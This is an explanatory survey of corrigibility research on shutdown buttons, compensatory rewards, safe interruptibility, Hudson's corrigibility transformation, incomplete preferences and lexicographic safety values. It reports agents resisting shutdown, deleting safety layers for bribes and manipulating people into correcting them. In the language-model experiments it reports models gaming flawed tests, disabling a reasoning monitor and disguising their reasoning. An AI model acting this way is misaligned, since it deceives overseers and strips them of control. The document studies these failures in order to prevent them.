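In the comments on *New paper*, the post in which Holtman announced his results, one reader objected that a model could learn to disable a separate safety layer. Holtman replied that the agent might know how to disable it but would have an incentive not to, unless it succumbed to an attack in a hostile universe. In one of his two examples of such universes, an Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's core and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. No design can survive this, so he concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible universe.

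In the other simulation, the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes f. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, after which its successor lobbied to delay the press. The agent therefore has an incentive to preserve the layer, but in this simulation six extra cars were enough to outweigh it. Holtman strengthened the incentive by subtracting 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent then refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

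Raising the penalty further causes other problems. An agent that loses too much from any change to its reward function may divert resources to elaborate defences against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It is also easier to blackmail, because it will hand over two cars to somebody who threatens to alter its reward function, even if the threat is barely credible.

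## Does the method work in agents that learn?

So far the agent has been a planner that calculates E(u) and E(v) from a model of the world. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually starts without these values. It tries actions, records the rewards and gradually estimates what each action is worth. If people interrupt it while it learns, the interruptions change those estimates. The agent may then learn to avoid or seek interruptions without reasoning about a button.

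Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for going outside to carry a box in. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Trips therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The reward function was right for the task, but the shutdowns distorted what the robot learned from it.

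A compensatory reward of 1 after each shutdown would make a trip worth 1 in any weather. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records instead is likely to introduce its own bias. If the person steps in only when the robot is about to drop a box, the remaining records contain only successful trips, so the robot learns that it never drops anything. This is another form of the mistake of conditioning on "no switch".

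### Interruptions as forced actions

Orseau and Armstrong change what the robot does instead of what it observes. During an interruption, the robot follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff, and records this as its own action. The task stays the same, since carrying the box would still have earned 1. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the robot learns from actions it didn't choose.

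Many learning methods keep a table that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. After every step, they move one estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means it can estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. It does this by valuing the next state according to the best action available there. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which makes it an *on-policy* method: it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including any interruptions.

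Suppose the robot values going outside at 0.8. Once outside, it values carrying a box at 1 and standing still at 0. It goes outside, which earns a reward of 0, and a person then makes it stand still. Both methods move their estimate halfway to the new figure, and we can ignore discounting.

| Method | Value of being outside | New estimate for going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1, for carrying a box | ½ · 0.8 + ½ · (0 + 1) = 0.9 |
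| Sarsa | 0, for standing still | ½ · 0.8 + ½ · (0 + 0) = 0.4 |

Sorting is worth 0.6, so after one interruption the Sarsa robot prefers to stay inside. If people interrupt half of its trips, its estimate of a trip's value will average about 0.5 in the long run, while the Q-learning robot's estimate approaches 1.

Under Armstrong's 2017 formula, the compensatory reward each robot needs is the reward it expects from its own policy minus the reward it expects from the imposed one. The Q-learning robot values being outside at 1 whatever it does next, so its compensatory reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The Sarsa robot expects 1 from carrying on and 0 from standing still, so it needs a compensatory reward of 1. The Q-learning robot also loses a reward when it is interrupted, but its update rule doesn't subtract that loss from the value of going outside.

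Orseau and Armstrong also fix Sarsa without compensatory rewards. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced. In the example, Safe Sarsa would normally use the value of carrying a box and arrive at 0.9, as Q-learning does.

Whether a method is off-policy does not reliably indicate whether it needs repair, so designers have to examine its particular learning rule. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one on-policy generalisation of Sarsa matches Q-learning in the long run, whereas Sarsa itself and evolution strategies, which are also on-policy, behave differently.

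### What safe interruptibility guarantees

An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as though none will ever happen again. To test this, we take the history of an interrupted agent and at each point compare what its own policy and the best policy would earn from there without further interruptions. The strong version of the definition requires the gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap.

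An agent that counts interruptions when maximising reward can fail this test forever. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or take a path that earns 1 per step but where people may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of one half, the path is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. If the forced action happens at least half the time, the path is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent always stays, which remains 0.2 worse than taking the path without interruptions. Sarsa ends up with the same behaviour.

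The guarantee also requires the button to fail sometimes. If people always stopped the agent at the same place, it would never find out what lay beyond it, so the proofs assume that each interruption can fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. That probability can be c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the button still fails about once in fourteen presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent fewer chances to learn.

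Orseau and Armstrong prove the weak version even for an idealised, unbuildable agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The online post *defining corrigible and useful goals* objects that the result depends on leaving the agent's policy and people's requests out of the world the agent learns about. An agent that understood why it sometimes stood still could predict the interruptions and plan around them.

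Safe interruptibility has the same reference level as one-way compensation, E(u), so the agent likewise neglects to prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. People would want it to leave its work in a safe state beforehand, but a robot that acts as though interruptions never happen won't do this. They think this problem may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, safely interruptible.

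### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Safe interruptibility deals with a temporary change of behaviour. Further training can change the objective itself, and an agent that understands its training may have reason to resist the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) converts almost any objective u into a version that gives the agent no reason to resist a switch, even if the agent knows about itself and the button.

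Hudson's example is an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a device elsewhere on the grid blocks such requests. If the agent can refuse requests, it will. If the designers make refusal impossible, the agent detours to the device. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

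The *corrigibility transformation* changes the agent's options and its reward:

1. The agent can refuse any request at no cost. Each action therefore comes in two versions, one that accepts a switch if people request it and one that refuses.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total u it would achieve by taking the refusing version and continuing to pursue u.
3. That prediction is its reward for the action, whichever version it chooses. Choosing to accept earns a fixed bonus, δ, on top.
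4. The agent is *myopic*, which means that it maximises the reward for its present action and gives later rewards no weight.

The reward for an action a is therefore

E(u | a, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts, and E(u | a, refusing) if it refuses.

A myopic agent still takes long-run u into account, because the prediction already covers it. As an invented example, suppose the target is worth 10, the chance of a request on the direct route is one half, the detour carries a penalty of 1, and δ is 0.5.

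| Action | Value under u | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting | 5 | 10.5 |
| Detour, refusing | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accepting | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it earns the bonus whether or not a request arrives. The size of the bonus doesn't affect the choice of route either, since both routes earn it.

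This is another form of one-way compensation. The reference level is E(u), where "no switch" means a request the agent refuses. The agent receives the whole amount in advance and nothing afterwards counts, so nobody has to estimate or subtract E(v).

Defining "no switch" as a refusal is similar to using a button that occasionally fails, and Taylor's objection to that design applies here too, because people may react to a refusal. The agent must be able to refuse without consequences, which takes more than making refusal technically possible. Suppose people cut the power after half of all refusals. On the direct route, a refusing agent would then lose the target one time in four, so the prediction falls to 7.5 and accepting earns 8. Accepting on the detour still earns 9.5, so the agent blocks the requests, although it would have accepted any that reached it.

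### The definition and the theorem

Hudson's definition of a corrigible objective is narrower than the usual idea of cooperating with correction. It covers only requests sent through *designated channels*, which people have approved, so that the agent can still resist anyone else who tries to change it. An objective is corrigible if the same actions would be optimal even if, in any set of states, a switch requested through these channels left the agent's objective unchanged. An agent with such an objective never chooses an action in order to avoid a requested switch. By this definition, the agent that blocked requests because it was avoiding a power cut, not the switch, still has a corrigible objective.

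The main theorem concerns *basic* objectives, which place no intrinsic value on which objective the agent holds. For every basic u, the transformation produces a corrigible objective. The proof is that the reward depends only on what would happen if the agent refused the switch, so altering the effects of accepting it cannot change the reward.

The theorem also states that, until the first request, the transformed agent achieves as much u as an agent that pursues u directly. This part assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever objective the agent holds, except that a switch may fail to take effect. Holtman's safety layer needed a similar assumption. Hudson expects violations of the assumption in practice to favour the transformed agent, since people may be more willing to cooperate with it. A further result is that no other corrigible objective would achieve more u if the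 agent's objective were certain to survive every request.

The transformation gives the agent no reason to avoid preventing requests if preventing them doesn't reduce its reward, so Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the channels reduce that reward at least slightly. As in Carey's example, the agent would still take the detour for any small, unrelated gain. δ wouldn't help because the agent earns it on either route.

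The theorem guarantees nothing about v. In the running example, the predictions for plans A, B and C are 10, 9 and 3, so the agent takes plan A, which leaves 2 for v, even if it knows that people are about to press the button. It will also accept Taylor's bet, gain nothing from learning what people want, and let a receiver's battery run down if replacing it would reduce u at all. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else, and suggests that designers use the original objective to prevent harm from shutdown. Designers would then have to write the necessary preparations into u by hand.

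The transformation removes the incentive to adopt a biased estimator. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters the estimator comes too late to raise the reward. Hudson proves that a transformed agent that is still myopic has no incentive to tamper with its objective, even if it has mistakenly learned to value the reward signal itself. Ordinary training might not produce a myopic agent. Hudson thinks, but does not show, that it is at least as reasonable to treat myopia as the default and long-term goals as something training has to add.

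### Agents that the agent builds

A corrigible agent is little use if it replaces itself with one that isn't. Hudson calls an objective *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to build also have recursively corrigible objectives. To get one, the designers extend the right of refusal to cover switches of objective in every agent the first agent builds, directly or through others. The first agent's reward is then set by a prediction in which a corrigible successor also keeps its objective, so the first agent loses nothing by building one.

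The designers also subtract a penalty from u for any action that creates an agent without the property, and then apply the transformation. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values any action could have. In the running example, if those values ranged from 3 to 10, a penalty above 7 would be enough.

The proof assumes that the designers know which actions to penalise. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, they could approximate this by penalising actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible objective, and leaves a full definition of creating an agent for later work. This approximation would miss an agent that hired an existing system or wrote a simple control program. The proof also guarantees equal performance only relative to an agent that already has the penalty in its objective. Both agents would do without an incorrigible helper even if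 it were the best way to achieve u.

### Learning the prediction

In most settings nobody can calculate the prediction exactly, so Hudson proposes learning it with an *actor-critic* system, a neural network in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts their value. The critic has to learn what follows a refusal while the actor is learning not to refuse. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so the critic can learn about both by observing either one. It still needs some real refusals to learn what happens when the agent refuses and a request does arrive.

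A commenter on *defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that this means running an incorrigible agent for many steps before the method works, which seems feasible only in a simulation. The reply was that a pretrained model with a good understanding of the world would shorten the process, and that training any powerful agent involves the same difficulty. The danger still remains in this case, because the critic needs experience of the behaviour that the designers want to prevent.

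A critic rewarded only for accuracy can also cause trouble, because it gets more reward by steering the actor towards actions with predictable results. Hudson proposes using two critics whose rewards sum to zero, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

### Two gridworld experiments

In Hudson's first experiment, two shutdown tiles lay between the agent and its target. Each shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent first pushed a button that disabled the tile. The agent could refuse shutdown requests from one tile, which counted as a designated channel, but not from the other, undesignated tile. The agent was supposed to disable only the undesignated tile, then walk to the target and accept a shutdown request on the way.

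Reaching the target earned 32. Hudson compared the transformed agent, which had a bonus of 8, with a standard actor-critic agent, two that earned an extra 2 or 128 for an accepted shutdown, and one that had no option to refuse. Each design went through 64 separate training runs. With both tiles active at the start, the trained agents behaved as follows:

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the target |
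|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra 2 for shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Extra 128 for shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |

Requests came only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to full acceptance. When the designated tile was inactive from the start, the transformed agent reached the target in every run, so it hadn't simply learned to stop.

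The comparison is weakened because the figures reflect how quickly the agents learned as well as their incentives. The agent with an extra 128 for shutdown earned four times as much for accepting as for reaching the target, yet it refused in three quarters of the runs. Before the main training, Hudson had trained all the agents on 512 episodes in which they always refused, and the 1,024 episodes that followed were evidently too few for this agent to learn that accepting earned more. The transformed agent earned its bonus for every accepting action, with or without a request, which is much easier to learn from.

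In the second experiment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. People supervised some of the unripe fruit, and picking one of those triggered, 90% of the time, a request to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The agent was meant to ignore supervision when picking fruit and to accept every request. Hudson trained each design 32 times and tested every trained agent in 1,024 random grids, for 32 steps each. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent accepted a switch, by the amount of fruit in the grid.

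| Agent | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed (bonus of 2) | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Extra 64 for a switch | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| No option to refuse | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Extra 1 for a switch | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Standard | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision instead. In the grids with the most fruit, it picked 0.33 supervised fruits per test, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent, and its harvest of ripe fruit fell from 8.09 to 5.44.

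The results for the large extra reward were close to those for the transformation here. Hudson writes in the main text that the agent with the extra reward often ignored a ripe fruit next to it to look for a supervised one, which is the incentive to cause a switch. But in the appendix, Hudson reports that this agent did not learn to head straight for supervised fruit, and attributes its lower figures to how rarely it received the reward. Either way, the transformed agent's policy was the closest to that of an agent trained without any requests.

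Neither experiment gave the agent a v that it could prepare for, as some of Holtman's simulations did.

### Language models

The latest version of *Corrigibility Transformation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), dated August 2026, includes a test on language models. Hudson gave three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The first prompt told them to exploit the flaws, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and that nobody would run their code if the monitor detected the plan. A second prompt added a command that could disable the monitor. A third kept the command but replaced the goal with a verbal version of the transformation, which told the model to think and write as though it were going to disable the monitor, without actually doing it.

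| Average over the three models | No way to disable the monitor | Could disable it | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73% | 1% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16% | 17% | 0.1% |

With the second prompt, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only a third of cases, partly because it often refused the task. Nearly all the attempts to disguise reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5.

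The third prompt told the models not to disable the monitor, so simple obedience could explain the main result. Hudson didn't compare this prompt with one that contained only that instruction. The models also didn't calculate expected values or receive compensatory rewards, so the test shows that they can follow a description of the transformed goal, but not that the reward would teach them that goal. Hudson expects training to instil the behaviour more robustly, but leaves that experiment to future work. No one appears to have published a test that trains a language model with such a reward.

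## Is indifference enough for an agent that accepts correction?

If an agent received exactly the right compensatory reward at every switch between objectives, and kept the reward scheme intact, it would have no reason to press the button that triggers the switch or to stop people from pressing it. But people who want to correct an agent may need more than indifference. They may need it to leave the button alone even when its calculations are slightly off, to suspect that its objective is wrong, and to help when the button is broken.

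### A balance that any error can tip

Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons concerns agents that prefer one result of a press to the other. Thorstad sets out its six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
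- It doesn't care about moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It cares about the consequences of tampering with the button, but not about tampering in itself.

Under these conditions, an agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley suggest that such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*. Roughly, completeness means that when an agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving or worsening one of them creates a preference. For example, an agent might have no preference between shutting down now and working for another hour, but it will resist shutdown if the hour becomes slightly more productive and seek shutdown if the hour becomes slightly less productive.

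A compensatory reward that is recalculated at each moment keeps the agent indifferent between the two outcomes through such changes. The theorems don't rule this out, because they describe what an agent does once it has a preference, and the reward prevents that preference from forming.

Errors in the payment itself are another matter. Suppose the agent is following plan A in the running example, and a bug makes the payment 8.05 instead of 8. A press is now worth 10.05, compared with 10 for no press. The agent can gain 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045 by raising the chance of a press from 0.1 to 1. In general, if the error is e and interfering costs k units of u and changes the chance of a press by d, the agent interferes when

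d · e > k.

In Thornley's theorem, the agent's choice affects only the probability of a press, so k is zero and any error is enough to motivate interference. Real interference usually takes some resources, which protects against small errors. But errors tend to grow with the stakes, and a capable agent will look for the way to interfere that takes the fewest resources.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

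Thornley instead proposes giving up completeness. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a *trajectory* is a possible "life" of the agent from start to shutdown. Here "preference" describes behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

People's preferences can have gaps like this. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Adding the chips improves the mint without making it better than the pistachio. A large enough change to either flavor would give most people a preference. Thornley's agent would still have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much the value of either changed.

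An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use, but Thornley argues that a competent agent won't see the choice that way. It never considers any length completely impossible, so both options leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. An agent with no preference between two outcomes also has no reason to pay for a change in their odds, just as somebody who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths, a property Thornley calls *neutrality*. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist a shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

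| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases.

One-way compensation leads to the same choice here, because it credits an early shutdown with the paperclips from a late one. Allowing shutdown is then worth 3 and resisting it is worth 2. The methods differ when the credit is wrong. Suppose a late shutdown would yield 3,000 paperclips for an agent that allows shutdown and 2,999 for one that resists, and the credit is 3 paperclips too low, an error of 0.1%. Allowing is then worth 0.9 · 2,997 + 0.1 · 3,000 = 2,997.3, and resisting is worth 0.1 · 2,996 + 0.9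 · 2,999 = 2,998.7, so the compensated agent resists. The neutral agent still allows the shutdown, because it never compares an early shutdown with a late one and so needs no credit.

A neutral agent might still block shutdown by accident. For example, it might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

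The agent might also treat its survival as evidence. Suppose that surviving after resisting shutdown would show that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is then better if shutdown comes early and worse if it comes late, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice. This is another case of managing the news, with the length of the trajectory as the news. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only slightly, raising its chance of a late shutdown from 0.1 to about 0.1001, because succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence of power.

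An agent with incomplete preferences can also make a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free, and this might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad objects to the drawback. He describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grids. Pressing a button made the game longer, and training rewarded agents for varying how long their games lasted. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

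Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and collects 100, while an agent trained to pick each length half the time averages 50.5. Both get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares each game's result with the best possible for its length. Thorstad compares the trained agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley's argument implies that an agent won't choose at random like this when its options are probabilities instead of fixed lengths. But the agent still puts no value on having more time to work, so if running out of power counts as shutdown, it won't spend a minute recharging to work for another hour.

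Thornley's proposal covers only when an agent stops, since neutrality does not make the agent start pursuing v after a button press. Compensatory rewards also cover what the agent does next.

### Doubt instead of payment

An agent that doubted its own objective would let people press the button because they may know something it doesn't. A compensated agent can be certain that u is right and still let them press it, because it loses nothing when they do. One online commenter on utility indifference thought the first agent's intellectual humility was the original motivation for studying corrigibility, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking it.

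The commenter suggested two solutions they considered more natural. The agent could treat its objective as uncertain and learn it from people, or it could adopt its users' wishes about when it should shut down or change. The commenter argued that both would probably work if researchers solved the rest of the AI control problem, and that anyone who studies indifference should therefore explain why these solutions are not enough.

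*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown along the lines of the first suggestion, as an *assistance game* in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and has to learn what they are. The person sends an instruction to shut down or continue, along with a record of choices that reveals their other preferences. One condition is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task must not depend on each other.

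*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives much of the explanation the commenter wanted. The researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because a button press amounts to one yes-or-no observation about what people want. They describe three ways an agent that learns preferences can go wrong. It can remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences. It can manipulate people, or its own sensors, so that it learns preferences that are easy to satisfy. Or it can work out in advance what it would eventually learn, and then ignore people who are frantically signaling that they made a mistake.

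A compensatory reward removes the motive for manipulation, because an easy objective earns the agent no more than a hard one. It also helps with an agent that thinks it already knows the answer. Suppose a humble agent is following plan A when somebody presses the button, and it now believes with probability r that v is the right objective. Carrying on achieves 10 if u is right, switching achieves 2 if v is right, and each achieves nothing otherwise. The agent obeys only if

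2r > 10 · (1 − r),

which means that r must be above 5/6. If it thinks people press the button by mistake three times in ten, it carries on. A compensated agent with the same belief switches anyway, because after the press its reward counts only v.

The commenter is still right that the compensated agent is not humble. Even if it found strong evidence that u was a mistake, it would keep pursuing u until somebody pressed the button, while a humble agent might stop and ask.

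### Can corrigibility be a fixed preference?

The AI researcher Alexander Turner asked whether an agent with fixed preferences over outcomes could be corrigible at all. In his model, an agent plans for ten steps and gets a reward only for its final position, which can be A, B or C. People correct it partway through by making it follow a policy that leads to A. Before they do, the agent can disable the correction and then go to any of the three positions. Turner calls the agent *weakly corrigible* if at least one of its best plans allows the correction, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

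If the reward depends only on the position, the agent never loses reward by disabling the correction, since it can still go to A. It is weakly corrigible only if A was already its favourite, in which case people didn't need to correct it.

The reward could also depend on whether people corrected the agent. There are then four possible endings: A after a correction, and A, B or C without one. Strict corrigibility requires A after a correction to be worth more than each of the other three. If we shuffled the four rewards among the endings, A after a correction would be worth the most in at most a quarter of the arrangements. With 99 positions instead of three, there would be 100 endings, and the fraction would be at most one in a hundred.

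People will want to be able to send the agent to any of the positions A, B and C. If the reward depends only on the position, the agent is weakly corrigible to all three corrections only if it values the positions equally, which leaves it without a goal. If the reward can depend on the correction, designers can make every corrected ending better than every uncorrected one. But then the agent has a reason to manipulate people into correcting it when they would normally leave it alone. Turner concludes that no fixed ranking of final outcomes can do what people want.

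Compensatory rewards cannot be expressed as a fixed ranking of outcomes, because the value of an outcome depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose u gives 0 for A, 10 for B and 3 for C. If people send the agent to A, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, and if they send it to C, the compensation is 10 − 3 = 7. The agent's total is 10 in both cases, the same as if it disabled the correction and went to B. It is therefore weakly corrigible to every correction and has no reason to provoke one, although it still has a goal. If a wall blocks the way to B, the best outcome the agent could have reached on its own is C, which is worth 3, so a correction that sends it to A is also worth 3 instead of 10.

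The agent is still coherent, because given a model of the world, the designers can assign one number to each complete history, compensatory rewards included, and the agent can maximise its expected value. Turner's argument therefore doesn't rule out rewards that depend on history. But it shows their limit, because a reward that exactly compensates the agent achieves only weak corrigibility. A bonus for each correction would make the agent prefer being corrected, which would again give it a reason to manipulate people. Hudson's bonus avoids this because the agent earns it for agreeing in advance to accept corrections, whether or not one comes.

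Turner found a partial solution that also makes the reward depend on how the world works. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. If people are about to shut the agent down, stopping them would greatly change those abilities, so the penalty discourages it. Turner says this is far from a full solution because it works only in a narrow range of cases, such as when shutdown follows immediately if the agent does nothing. He has since added a warning that his analysis treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works.

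### Ranking deference above the task

An indifferent agent meets only part of the original specification. According to Thorstad's summary, Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would tolerate or assist correction, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed. A compensated agent has no reason to lie about the button to change the chance of a press, but it will lie about anything if that achieves more u.

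Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) similarly argues that utility indifference fails to ensure honesty or the corrigibility of an agent's successors. It instead proposes scoring the agent on five components ranked *lexicographically*, so that a lower-ranked component matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. In practice, the design adds the scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain in task performance can make up for a loss on a safety component.

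The setting is an *off-switch game* in which neither the agent nor the person sees the full state of the world. The agent may send a message, and then either acts without permission, waits for the person to approve the action, or shuts itself down. The weights in this table are invented but satisfy the required gaps:

| Component | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 74 |
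| Access to the switch | Minus the change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing | 50 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | 42 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in other measures, from 0 to 1, compared with doing nothing | 41 |
| Task | Between −10 and +10 | 1 |

The agent would lose 2 · 74 = 148 by acting without permission and could gain at most 145 (84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task), so it waits. It would lose 84 by lying and could gain at most 61. If the smallest possible side effect has a penalty of 0.5, the agent would lose at least 20.5 by causing one and could gain at most 20 from the task.

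Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, tells the truth, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, has the least impact it can, and pursues the task within those limits. Unlike a compensated agent, this agent strictly prefers to defer, so a small error doesn't change its choice.

A second theorem bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly or plans badly. The chance is at most the total error multiplied by the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. With the weights above, the margins are 3, 23 and 0.5, and the sum is about 2.4, so a total error of 0.01 limits the chance of a violation to about 2.4%. Larger weights would widen the margins but also magnify any mistake in scoring deference or truthfulness.

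Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, but this version is much weaker. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The theorem assumes that each margin is larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. The margin for low impact is at most the weight on low impact, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than a quarter of the sum. The assumption can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, which means that γ is below 1/9 and the agent barely considers the future. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, five rounds multiply the error by 11,111.

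The theorem doesn't show that the agent would choose to build corrigible successors either, because every new agent in the model inherits the five components by assumption. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker overwrites these components, no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

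The design also doesn't make the agent helpful about correction. An agent that says nothing gets the same score for truthfulness as one that volunteers a warning. The score for access to the switch penalizes any change, including an improvement. If a broken switch has a 0.2 chance of working and the agent could raise that to 0.9, the repair would lower its score by 0.7 · 50 = 35. The task can add at most 20, so the agent leaves the switch broken even if repairing it is the task. Nayebi's list of requirements includes obeying the switch and passing it on, but omits the tendency to repair safety measures.

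### What would count as a solution?

In 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether anyone had solved the problem of switching an agent between two objectives. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints MIRI's account, which presents the problem as open. MIRI rejects rescaling u and v, then imagines a computer scientist proposing "some other clever idea". MIRI replies that this idea amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would terrify its user after every setback, because if setbacks always lead to a press, an AI that rules out presses must also rule out setbacks.

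The commenter who devised the London example replied that known payments already solve the narrow problem. The commenter had devised the example independently, then found that it closely matched Armstrong's utility indifference with a known fix for managing the news. If MIRI's objection is aimed at all such payments, the commenter has the stronger argument. Plan A, for example, has an even chance of lowering E(u) to 5 or raising it to 15. Under the 2015 formula, an agent that frightens people into pressing after every setback values the plan at 15, because only the cases where E(u) rises end without a press. If the payment depends on the history, a press after a setback is worth 5, so the plan is worth 10 whether or not the agent frightens anybody.

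Other commenters questioned MIRI's confidence that the problem is hard. One pointed out that Soares and colleagues considered only agents that maximise expected utility. Another said that mature research would look like twenty papers, each testing a different setting with weaker assumptions. The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only top-level goal, so that it would want people to correct it rather than being indifferent to correction. He thought it might be possible to build such an agent without a major theoretical breakthrough, although he considers the attempt very risky.

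MIRI's researchers treat the two-objective problem as a test case for a larger problem. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an essay on the website of their book, argues that obstacles in simple models probably reflect messier ones in reality, and that special exceptions for moments of correction are more fragile than a unified set of dispositions. MIRI's agent would have to preserve the switch, pass it on, and learn preferences without manipulating anyone. The commenter asks only that the agent never gain by controlling the button. A compensatory reward that depends on the history can meet the commenter's standard, but it fails MIRI's if the agent would delete it to save a little memory.
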